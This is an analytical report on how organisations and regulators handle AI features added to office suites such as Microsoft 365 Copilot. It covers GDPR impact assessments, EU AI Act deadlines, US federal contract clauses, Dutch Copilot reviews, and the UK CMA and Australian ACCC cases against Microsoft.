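*Claude, Anthropic, and the Microsoft Contract*, a guide for privacy officers, states that any organisation using Copilot already has Anthropic in its data flow. That is too broad, because Anthropic's models were initially off for European customers. The guide is more useful on staff who also use Claude directly. Their data reaches Anthropic under a separate contract, so a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) has to cover both routes.

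The subprocessor notices required by Article 28 don't cover AI that the vendor runs itself. Google supplies the Gemini models behind its Gmail summaries, so it can add the summaries without engaging another AI company. A customer relying on those notices would not learn that the software had begun summarizing long email threads.

### When a DPIA is required

Article 35 of the GDPR covers that case better. It requires a DPIA before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly when the processing uses new technology, and it does not mention a purchase. Its examples include large-scale use of health data and automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects. The controller must also review the assessment, where necessary, when the risk changes.

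An assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce those risks. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* recommends rating each risk by likelihood and severity on a four-level scale. It also advises German lawyers, tax advisers and auditors to assess client confidentiality separately, because breaching it can be a crime.

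An AI feature that can search every employee's mailbox at a hospital probably needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Not every feature does, and one that suggests the next word in a spreadsheet formula probably doesn't. The law makes the customer responsible for this judgement, which it can't make without knowing about the feature. If the vendor switches on a high-risk feature before the DPIA is ready, the customer is still responsible for the missing assessment.

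Denmark's government IT agency, Statens It, has at least planned for features that arrive later. Its *Konsekvensanalyse af anvendelse af Microsoft 365* (2026), which assesses the wider office suite, includes a section on applications and services added after the assessment. A company can do something similar by requiring a short screening of each new AI feature, even if no purchase is involved.

### What the EU AI Act requires of employers

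The AI Act imposes further duties on organisations that use AI, which it calls deployers. Most of these duties depend on what the AI is for. For example, AI for selecting job applicants falls into the stricter high-risk category. An office assistant that summarises meetings is not normally in that category, but a single HR manager could move it there by asking it to rank CVs.

| Date | What applies from then |
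|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | Bans, including one on most AI that infers employees' emotions |
| **2 August 2026** | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| **2 December 2027** | Duties for most listed high-risk uses, including recruitment |
| **2028** | The whole Act |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reported that Regulation 2026/1744 had recently moved the third date back from August 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act takes full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly give Brussels more time. For companies with built-in assistants, the delay also means that the HR manager's experiment carries fewer obligations under the Act for another year or so, although the GDPR still applies to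 the applicants' data.

Once the high-risk duties apply, a deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must tell affected staff and their representatives before using such a system at work. Mills adds that a deployer that repurposes another company's AI for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops or markets a system. Those obligations are much heavier, and a firm that bought an office suite is unlikely to have prepared for them.

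Article 50 will affect fewer office workers. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. These duties don't cover an email summary that stays inside the company. The original Act also required employers to make sure staff understood the AI they used, but the European Commission later proposed softening that duty, so employers should check the amended wording.

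National employment law can require consultation much earlier. In Germany, a works council must agree before an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring staff behaviour or performance. An assistant that logs prompts or counts active users may well qualify, and the law has no exception for software that arrives in an update.

### US federal rules on added AI

American agencies have a weak instruction on features added during a contract. Vought wrote that agencies "should consider, where relevant, requiring vendors" to notify them before integrating new AI features, so an agency that considers requiring notice and decides against it appears to have complied. The paragraph containing this instruction presents it as a requirement of an earlier section, but that section is about a shared library of purchasing advice.

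The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. It encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. It also suggests that agencies may favour vendors that don't tie products together, one of the few references to bundling in federal guidance on AI purchasing.

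Office suites may escape these requirements, because the memorandum exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor". Agencies have to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. In Vought's example, a word processor with suggested text would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI probably would not. A suite could gradually move from the first kind to the second without anyone signing a new contract or reassessing whether it is exempt.

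The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the federal government, later took a broader approach. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell, 2026) describes a June draft that still exempted models embedded in common commercial products. The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI. Contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

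| | Memorandum M-25-22 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Office suites** | Exempt if AI is embedded in a common product with other substantial uses | Covered if AI is a material feature and handles government data |
| **Changes to announce** | New AI features, if the agency chooses to require it | Changes that make bias, safeguards or performance materially worse |
| **When to announce them** | Before integration | Within seven days of identifying the change |
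| **Power to refuse** | Whatever the agency negotiates | The agency can suspend use of the model at any time |
| **Existing contracts** | Applies at renewal | At the contracting officer's discretion |

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's AI clause does not apply to a contract if the government doesn't require the product's AI, access it or use it to process government data. This may give vendors a reason to leave AI off in federal accounts. If a vendor switches it on for everyone, the clause could apply as soon as a government employee opens the assistant.

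The clause also overrides conflicting click-wrap terms, so an employee who clicks "I agree" on a new AI feature doesn't change the government's contract. Vendors' standard terms rarely give private customers that protection.

The duty to announce changes is limited. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies a harmful change, so the notice may arrive after staff have been using the worse version. A feature that works perfectly but reads more mailboxes might not count as harmful. According to Alston Privacy, the June draft had asked for 30 days' notice before a contractor added or replaced a model.

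When a model is replaced, the final clause requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model while the old one is still running, for 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. If another company is retiring the model and controls the timing, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to provide early access.

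Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that took the full five business days to pass this on would give its customer 54 days' notice. That is enough for a 30-day test, provided the customer already has a set of test tasks.

Agencies can also run their own automated tests on the product as staff use it. This is useful because a vendor's demonstration may use different settings or a different model from the agency's tenant.

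Public debate about the clause focused on other issues. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), lawyers and civil-liberties groups mostly discussed the government's power to judge a model's political bias. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw improvements but feared that parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of public contracts. Because the agency can suspend a model "at any time", a company might reasonably hesitate to build a federal service around one.

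### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

The most useful public reviews of Microsoft 365 Copilot come from the Netherlands, where two bodies negotiate with large software vendors on behalf of many organisations. SLM Rijk, part of the justice ministry, negotiates for central government, and SURF, an IT cooperative, negotiates for education and research. Both used the consultancy Privacy Company to carry out their assessments.

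SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo of 18 December to government IT officials, presented the first results of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) together with a fundamental-rights assessment. The DPIA had found four high risks, and the two bodies advised organisations not to use Copilot for now. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note for municipalities, warned that organisations often fail to restrict access to documents in SharePoint. It also noted that Microsoft stores prompts and answers, but that it was unclear how long.

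Amsterdam then decided not to start a planned pilot. Privacy-Web's *Privacy risicos voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* reports that a headline about "municipalities" reconsidering Copilot concerned only that city. The episode is therefore better evidence of one council's caution than of a national retreat.

Microsoft responded to the findings with written commitments, which Belghmidi reproduces in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. SURF announced new ratings on 11 September 2025, after what PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* calls extensive negotiations.

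| Date | High risks | Medium risks | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2024** | 4 | n/a | Do not use Copilot for now |
| **September 2025** | 0 | 2 | Consider limited use, with many precautions |
| **May 2026** | 0 | 2 | Unchanged |

Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) identifies two medium risks: inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's retention of certain technical usage data for 18 months. It rates nine other risks as low, but only if the institution takes the recommended measures. One of these is to block Copilot's access to Bing, which Microsoft normally leaves on. A university that accepts Microsoft's defaults therefore can't rely on the ratings.

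The assessment for education also covers only paid licences that let Copilot read an institution's documents, not the Copilot Chat that comes with ordinary subscriptions. The most thorough public review therefore applies to a product that customers have to order separately.

A safeguard can need its own review, as one of the findings shows. Microsoft has added a filter that stops Copilot from making judgements about employees based on their workplace messages, and says it developed the filter in dialogue with works councils. Privacy Company wanted institutions to be able to adjust or disable the filter because it could make answers incomplete, but staff representatives might not welcome that option.

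Cornelissen (2025), in *DPIA update Copilot*, described the September result as a change from a red flag to an orange light. Cornelissen's employer, Wortell, sells Microsoft services, but Privacy Company also used orange. Kimmijser (2026), who leads Microsoft's Dutch public-sector business, gave a more favourable account in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, emphasising that public bodies can deploy Copilot responsibly, whereas SURF had told them to exercise restraint. Kimmijser is also the source here for the May 2026 result.

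SURF had planned to reassess after about six months, but the result took more than eight. In the meantime, Microsoft changed both the terms and the European defaults for Claude. Even a well-funded assessment may be out of date before anyone reads it. The collective approach still has a clear advantage, because Microsoft changed its product and made commitments that a single school would have struggled to obtain.

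### The European Parliament switches AI off

In February 2026 the European Parliament's IT department disabled built-in AI on work devices without waiting for a full assessment, because it could not establish where the data went. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists the disabled features as writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and summaries of web pages. Email, calendars and other ordinary applications stayed on.

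The two press accounts differ on which devices this affected. The Next Web mentions only tablets and smartphones, while Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* includes laptops. The Parliament declined to name the manufacturers or operating systems, so the decision isn't evidence against any particular vendor.

Support staff explained in an email that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could do itself. They were still assessing how much data was involved "as these features continue to evolve", and considered it safer to keep the features off across the whole institution until they knew.

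The Parliament also advised members to check the AI settings on their own phones and not to expose work emails to tools that scan content. It could only advise this, because it can't configure personal phones. A member who misses the summaries may forward a long document to a private account, which would be worse for confidentiality than the feature the Parliament disabled.

### Comparing the remedies

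Customers can ask for better contract terms, do more checking themselves, or turn AI off.

| Remedy | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| **Longer notice** | Useful features arrive later for everyone | Does nothing if the customer cannot refuse |
| **Off-by-default clause** | Some worthwhile features stay off | The vendor may call a new feature an improvement |
| **Right to refuse and keep the service** | The vendor must support the product with and without the feature | The price may stay the same, and the older version may get worse |
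| **Standing review of release notes** | Staff time every week | Finds problems but cannot fix them |
| **Blanket disabling** | Staff lose useful tools | Some features have no switch, and staff may turn to personal accounts |

Sixty days' notice would have been enough for the Dutch insurer, but it would not help a small firm whose Google plan lacks the relevant switch. Notice also has to reach the right person, so a contract should name a privacy contact as well as the administrator.

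An off-by-default clause suits an organisation that is slow to act, because new features stay off until it approves them. The clause's effect depends largely on how it defines a new feature. A list of product names would soon be out of date, so it would be better to require approval whenever a change lets the AI read a new source of data, sends data to another company or region, or lets the software take actions it could not take before. A faster model that writes the same summaries under the same terms could then be introduced without approval.

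The right to refuse a new feature is most valuable when a customer would find it hard to leave the vendor. Without that right, a customer that objects to one feature can risk losing the whole suite, as with Microsoft's suite-wide cancellation rule. GitHub's merged Copilot had the same weakness on a smaller scale. A customer that also wants a lower bill after refusing a feature must negotiate it separately.

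Small firms can seldom negotiate any of these terms, but they can review new features regularly. Screening Microsoft's 1,100 new features a year at five minutes each would take about 92 hours, or less than two hours a week. The reviewer also needs permission to refuse a feature immediately, or features will often be switched on before the review is finished.

Disabling all AI features is the quickest option but the hardest to maintain, because each new control may be switched on by default. It is easiest to justify for a short period, while an organisation finds out what a feature does. The organisation also needs to offer staff an approved alternative, or at least tell them when to expect one.

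Vendors reply that they update their software too often to wait for every customer. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports a concern that change notices could not keep up with AI updates. In its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to replace its absolute wording on "material change". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft departed from common commercial practice.

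The objection is strong for security repairs, which protect customers only if they arrive quickly. It also has some force for models, because a vendor can't keep every old model running until no customer wants it. Refusals are also expensive to support, because ten optional features produce 1,024 possible combinations, and a fault may appear in only one of them.

Vendors have a much weaker case for switching on a new feature before the customer's review than for installing the update that contains it. A vendor can install new code for everyone on its own schedule and leave the feature off in tenants that haven't chosen it, so only customers who are still deciding have to wait for the feature. Microsoft and Google already run the same products with different defaults in Europe and elsewhere, and GitHub leaves previews off until an administrator approves them.

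## Competition and consumer cases over bundled AI

A competition authority may be able to make a vendor sell an office suite without the AI, which few customers can negotiate themselves. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is deciding whether Microsoft's business software is powerful enough to need special rules, and Copilot is part of the case. In Australia, the consumer regulator accuses Microsoft of hiding a cheaper plan without Copilot. An earlier European case over Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging application, shows what an unbundling order might look like.

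### The UK investigation of Microsoft

The CMA opened its investigation on 14 May 2026. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status (SMS), a designation that lets it impose conduct rules on a powerful technology firm. Comments closed on 13 November, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*. The CMA published the responses on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the page for its *Proposed decision* (2026). It can extend that deadline by up to three months for special reasons.

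Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Microsoft would be the third company designated, after Google and Apple (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*).

The case covers five kinds of software for organisations: office suites, PC operating systems, server operating systems, databases and security software. The CMA may treat them as one "ecosystem" because customers use them together. More than one million UK businesses and public bodies use the products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026).

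The CMA set out its initial grounds in its *Notice under Section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*.

| Condition for designation | What it requires | The CMA's evidence in May |
|---|---|---|
| **UK link** | The activity matters to the UK, for example because it has many users there | 20 to 30 million UK users of Microsoft's office software at work |
| **Turnover** | Over £25 billion worldwide is enough | About £214 billion |
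| **Substantial and entrenched market power** | Competition is weak and likely to stay weak | Discounts for buying several products, costs of switching, high profits |
| **Strategic significance** | Great size, many dependent businesses, or power to extend into other activities or shape how other firms behave | Most UK businesses and public bodies rely on the software |

The CMA has to look at least five years ahead to find that market power is entrenched, so much of the argument is about whether AI will weaken or strengthen Microsoft's hold on office software. In October the CMA said Microsoft had a "strong position" in all five areas.

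### How the case treats Copilot

The CMA's investigation included Copilot from the start, both the features inside applications such as Word and Outlook and the assistant in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. In May, the CMA had not yet decided how many of Microsoft's other AI products to include. It defined each area by what the software does, so Microsoft could not remove a feature from the investigation by renaming it. The investigation excludes consumer subscriptions.

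The CMA's invitation to comment, *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), sets out the main concerns. One is that customers may not consider a rival product when the company already includes something similar, especially if Microsoft adds new tools to a package they already buy. The CMA accepts that bundles can also bring discounts and convenience.

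It asked separately about default settings, "pre-enabled functionality" and the prominence of Microsoft's own products on screen. It pointed out that some AI features become more valuable as they learn from use. If so, a rival could find it hard to overcome the few months' head start a default provides, even if the customer later gets a free choice.

The CMA also wants to know whether rivals can connect to Microsoft's software and its customers' data on fair terms. An assistant that can't read a company's files is a poor substitute for one that can, however good its model is.

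All of this concerns whether customers can choose another company's product. An accountancy firm that wants no AI in its email has a different complaint. If the CMA made Microsoft give rival assistants equal prominence, competition might improve, but the firm would have more assistants to review and turn off.

The October proposal left AI for further work. Before taking any action, the CMA still plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether Copilot's rivals can compete on equal terms, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (2026). EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists AI features among the subjects of possible further work, alongside cloud licensing, interoperability and security software.

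### What the CMA could require

If the CMA designates Microsoft, it can impose two kinds of measure. One is a conduct requirement, a rule written for the designated firm. The rule must promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and the CMA must consult on it and consider whether it is effective and proportionate. The CMA doesn't have to show that the firm has already caused harm.

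Before making a pro-competition intervention, the CMA has to carry out a separate investigation and find an adverse effect on competition, which takes longer and requires more evidence.

The CMA hasn't chosen any remedy for Copilot. The options below are based on the concerns it raised and on what respondents asked for, and each would help different customers.

| Possible requirement | Customer who wants a rival's assistant | Customer who wants no assistant |
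|---|---|---|
| **Sell the suite without Copilot for less** | Pays less for a product it won't use | Can refuse the AI and save money |
| **Give rivals the same access to work data** | Gets a more useful alternative | No benefit |
| **Show a neutral choice of assistants at setup** | Sees the alternatives | Benefits only if "none" is a choice |
| **Keep AI off until an administrator chooses** | Microsoft loses its head start | Keeps control without having to act |
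| **Stop sales staff favouring the bundle** | Gets a fairer quote at renewal | Benefits only if a version without AI is for sale |

The fourth option would help customers most with the data-protection reviews they now struggle to finish in time. But it is the hardest to justify as a competition measure, because it would delay a useful feature even for customers who have no interest in a rival product.

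The CMA may accept voluntary changes instead. Amazon and Microsoft promised such changes for cloud services in March 2026, but by October the CMA thought the companies could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

None of these measures would apply automatically in February. The case will not help UK administrators decide what to do about Claude before 9 December or handle the next few changes to default settings.

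### Where the submissions disagree

In June the CMA published the first round of responses. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reported that one came from a parish council. Microsoft's competitors mostly wanted designation and quick action. The Open Cloud Coalition asked for conduct requirements without delay.

An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) asked for rules requiring Microsoft to give other assistants the same access to work data as Copilot, stop presenting its own AI as the default, and stop bundling it with office software. To enforce equal access, the company proposed that Microsoft's own AI products use only the public connections available to everyone else, which would give Microsoft a reason to keep them working well.

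The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s Business Software Ecosystem* (2026) asked the CMA to make Microsoft sell Copilot independently of Microsoft 365. The full Copilot is already sold separately, but only to customers with a Microsoft subscription. The coalition wants any rule to cover the software's functions, not just its name, since Microsoft could otherwise sell "Copilot" separately and put the same functions back into Microsoft 365 under another name. It also wants Microsoft to give an independent monitor access to its sales records.

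The coalition's best argument is that an independent supplier has to get through budget approval, a security review and customer onboarding, while Microsoft can put its assistant in an application that staff already use. Avoiding the review gives the vendor a commercial advantage and exposes the customer to risk. A rival with better privacy protection might even be delayed because the customer reviews it properly.

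In *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), the technology-policy think tank ITIF argued against designation. It said that Copilot has no substantial market power because it competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and others. It also said that ordinary competition law can deal with bundling and defaults when they cause harm, and that the CMA's five-part "ecosystem" is too broad to identify where competition is failing.

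Microsoft (2026) replied that all five products face strong competition and that companies across the industry now add AI to existing software. It also said some customers, particularly small firms and public bodies with few resources, reasonably prefer one supplier, which is true of many of them.

The two sides disagree about several facts that the CMA can investigate.

| Question | Microsoft or ITIF | Microsoft's rivals |
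|---|---|---|
| **Is Copilot optional?** | It is a paid add-on that administrators control | Copilot Chat comes with most enterprise licences |
| **Can another assistant work as well?** | Others can use the same connections as Microsoft | Copilot gets better access to data and better placement |
| **Do customers combine suppliers?** | Many do | They use rivals for only part of their needs |
| **Will AI weaken Microsoft?** | Yes, because it makes competing software easier to build | No, because AI needs work data held in Microsoft's products |

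On the first question, both descriptions are accurate but concern different products. Microsoft is describing the full Copilot, so its description doesn't answer the complaint about the included Copilot Chat.

The second question matters most to customers that want a different assistant. Microsoft says it supports open standards such as the Model Context Protocol. But the anonymous provider says a customer may need a Copilot licence before another company's agent can use Work IQ, the service that supplies Copilot with context from emails, meetings and files. At list price, the licence would add $30 a month to the cost of the rival product.

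The provider is tentative about how large the gap is, and acknowledges that some of the same functions may be partly available through Microsoft's ordinary connections. Such a connection may still be slower, or omit the document a user has open. The CMA could settle much of this by testing Copilot and a rival on the same tasks in the same tenant.

Microsoft cites companies that use Microsoft 365 with Okta, an independent service for managing staff log-ins, as evidence that customers combine suppliers. These companies have already chosen at least one non-Microsoft product, so they are probably more willing than most to mix suppliers. The rivals' evidence has a similar weakness. One coalition member, a security company, says it loses 6% of its customers a year, all to Microsoft's bundle, but the company is unnamed and the figure is its own.

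Some evidence suggests that placement affects use. The coalition cites Microsoft's report that Copilot use rose by 27% in Word, 30% in Outlook, 33% in Excel and 43% in PowerPoint after a redesign put it more directly into those applications. Microsoft cautioned that these were short-term changes, and the coalition mentions no comparison group. The increases also don't show whether the added use came from people who would otherwise have chosen a rival.

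Microsoft cites 900 million monthly users for Gemini and 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT when discussing AI's future effect. Those totals include people using the services at home, and they are little evidence of which assistant can read a company's files. ITIF's point about new competitors is stronger for tasks that need no company data, such as designing slides from a short description.

Microsoft and the coalition also disagree about the pace of innovation. Microsoft says it adds 1,100 new features a year, but the coalition found only 25 changes listed for Microsoft 365 in 2026, compared with 169 recent releases for Google Workspace. The two sides were apparently counting different things, and neither side's figures show whether competition prompted the changes.

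Both the anonymous provider and the coalition want the CMA to include GitHub. The provider says that since 24 April 2026 GitHub has used Copilot data from its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train AI models unless the user opts out. Those are individual plans, but developers at some small companies presumably use them for work. The case does not cover Google's decision to include Gemini in every Workspace plan, although many Workspace administrators have fewer ways to refuse.

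### The Teams commitments

In September 2025 the European Commission accepted legally binding commitments from Microsoft over Teams. Microsoft agreed to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price, help rival collaboration tools work with its products, and let customers take their data elsewhere. The suites without Teams cost €1 to €8 less per user per month, depending on the suite. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on interoperability and moving data last ten.

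The size of the discount largely determines whether unbundling helps a rival. Suppose a company with 500 staff wants a messaging tool that costs €8 per user per month. If its suite costs €2 less per user without Teams, switching costs the company an extra €3,000 a month, but if the suite costs €8 less, switching costs nothing extra. A company that doesn't want a replacement saves money in either case.

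Microsoft applies the commitments worldwide, but they are not legally enforceable in the UK. ITIF, which opposes UK designation, says they prove that ordinary competition law works, while the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which supports designation, considers them evidence that it works too late. Slack, a rival messaging service, complained to the Commission in July 2020 and waited more than five years for the commitments. In that time, Teams became part of daily work at many companies.

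The coalition also says that the separation has done little for competition, because Microsoft's sales staff still promote the bundle and the discount doesn't cover the cost and trouble of switching. This is plausible, but the coalition gives no sales figures. It wrote less than nine months after the Commission accepted the commitments, and large customers typically sign for three years, so many of them had not yet reached a renewal.

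A similar discount for Copilot Chat would probably help customers that want no AI more than it would help rival assistants. If Microsoft had to sell its suites without Copilot Chat for $1 less per user per month, a company with 1,000 staff would save $12,000 a year. An independent assistant at $20 per user per month would cost that company $240,000 a year, so the discount would cover 5% of the cost. Even a $3 discount, the full amount by which Microsoft raised the price of E3 in July, would cover only 15%.

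Rivals might therefore gain more from equal access to data than from unbundling. But a lower price would give buyers a reason to ask whether their company wants the AI.

### The Australian case over consumer plans

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025, after Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions and raised their prices. The annual price rose 45% for the Personal plan, from A$109 to A$159, and 29% for the Family plan, from A$139 to A$179.

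The ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could pay the higher price or cancel. It says they had a third choice, a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price and no Copilot, which they saw only if they started to cancel. Classic was A$50 a year cheaper for Personal and A$40 cheaper for Family. If all of these subscribers would have chosen Classic, they paid A$108 million to A$135 million a year more than they needed to, but the true figure would be lower because some presumably wanted Copilot.

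In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to subscribers, saying it could have been clearer about the Classic plans, and offered to refund the difference to people who switched to one by the end of the year. The court must still decide whether the original messages misled anyone. The ACCC is seeking penalties and compensation for consumers.

The case concerns what Microsoft told households about an option they had. It doesn't challenge Microsoft's right to include Copilot or charge more for it. The case applies to business customers only by analogy, because Microsoft doesn't offer a cheaper version of its main business suites without Copilot Chat, so it has no such option to conceal from them. Business customers also buy under different contracts, often through a reseller.

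The analogy is still useful in two ways. It shows that a notice can describe a new feature accurately but omit the one fact a customer needs to refuse it. The Classic plans also show that Microsoft can sell and support its office software without Copilot, at least for households. If Microsoft told the CMA that a business version without Copilot was impractical, the CMA could reasonably ask how it differs from the household version.

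### Other investigations

Most other investigations of Microsoft concern issues other than bundled AI. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing lists cases in the United States, Brazil and Japan, where the authority raided Microsoft's offices in February 2026. It describes all of them as about licensing practices, the terms on which customers can run Microsoft's software on other companies' clouds.

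Germany's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft is of "paramount significance" across markets, which allows the authority to prohibit certain conduct by the company. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes obligations on the largest platforms, applies to Windows but not to Microsoft's office suites. UK rules on Copilot would therefore go further than the EU's current ones, and ITIF objects to them partly for that reason.

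The closest parallel involving another company is in Italy, where the competition authority opened an investigation in July 2025 into whether Meta had abused its market power by adding its AI assistant to WhatsApp without users asking for it. In December 2025 the authority ordered Meta to suspend, during the investigation, terms that would have excluded rival chatbots from WhatsApp. Like the Australian case, this one mainly concerns a product for individuals, who have no administrator to refuse the feature for them.

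### Evidence that only authorities can obtain

The CMA can compel Microsoft and its competitors to hand over information. It has used Microsoft's figures to estimate that the company's segment that includes office software earned very high margins between 2021 and 2025. The CMA took this as a sign that customers have limited power to negotiate lower prices.

Internal documents can also reveal why a company bundled a product. The anonymous provider of AI services quotes the Commission's Teams decision as describing a "defensive leveraging strategy" that Microsoft itself recognised had been effective. The Commission accepted Microsoft's commitments without finding that it had broken the law, although the provider presents the passage as an established conclusion. The CMA records that Microsoft disputes the Commission's preliminary conclusions, and the CMA says it weighs them accordingly.

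The most useful records on Copilot would show how many tenants have ever changed a default, how often staff at those tenants use a rival assistant, and what Microsoft's managers expected when they chose the setting. The CMA has also commissioned interviews with customers about how they buy software and whether they could switch, according to its case page, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). Interviews can show whether anyone in a company considered an alternative, but not how common that is.

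The public will see only part of this evidence, because the CMA removes confidential figures or replaces them with ranges, as it did for the number of users. If the CMA designates Microsoft in February, it will have established that Microsoft holds lasting market power. The designation would not settle whether including Copilot has harmed customers or rivals. The CMA could regulate the bundle without settling this, because a conduct requirement needs no proof of past harm.
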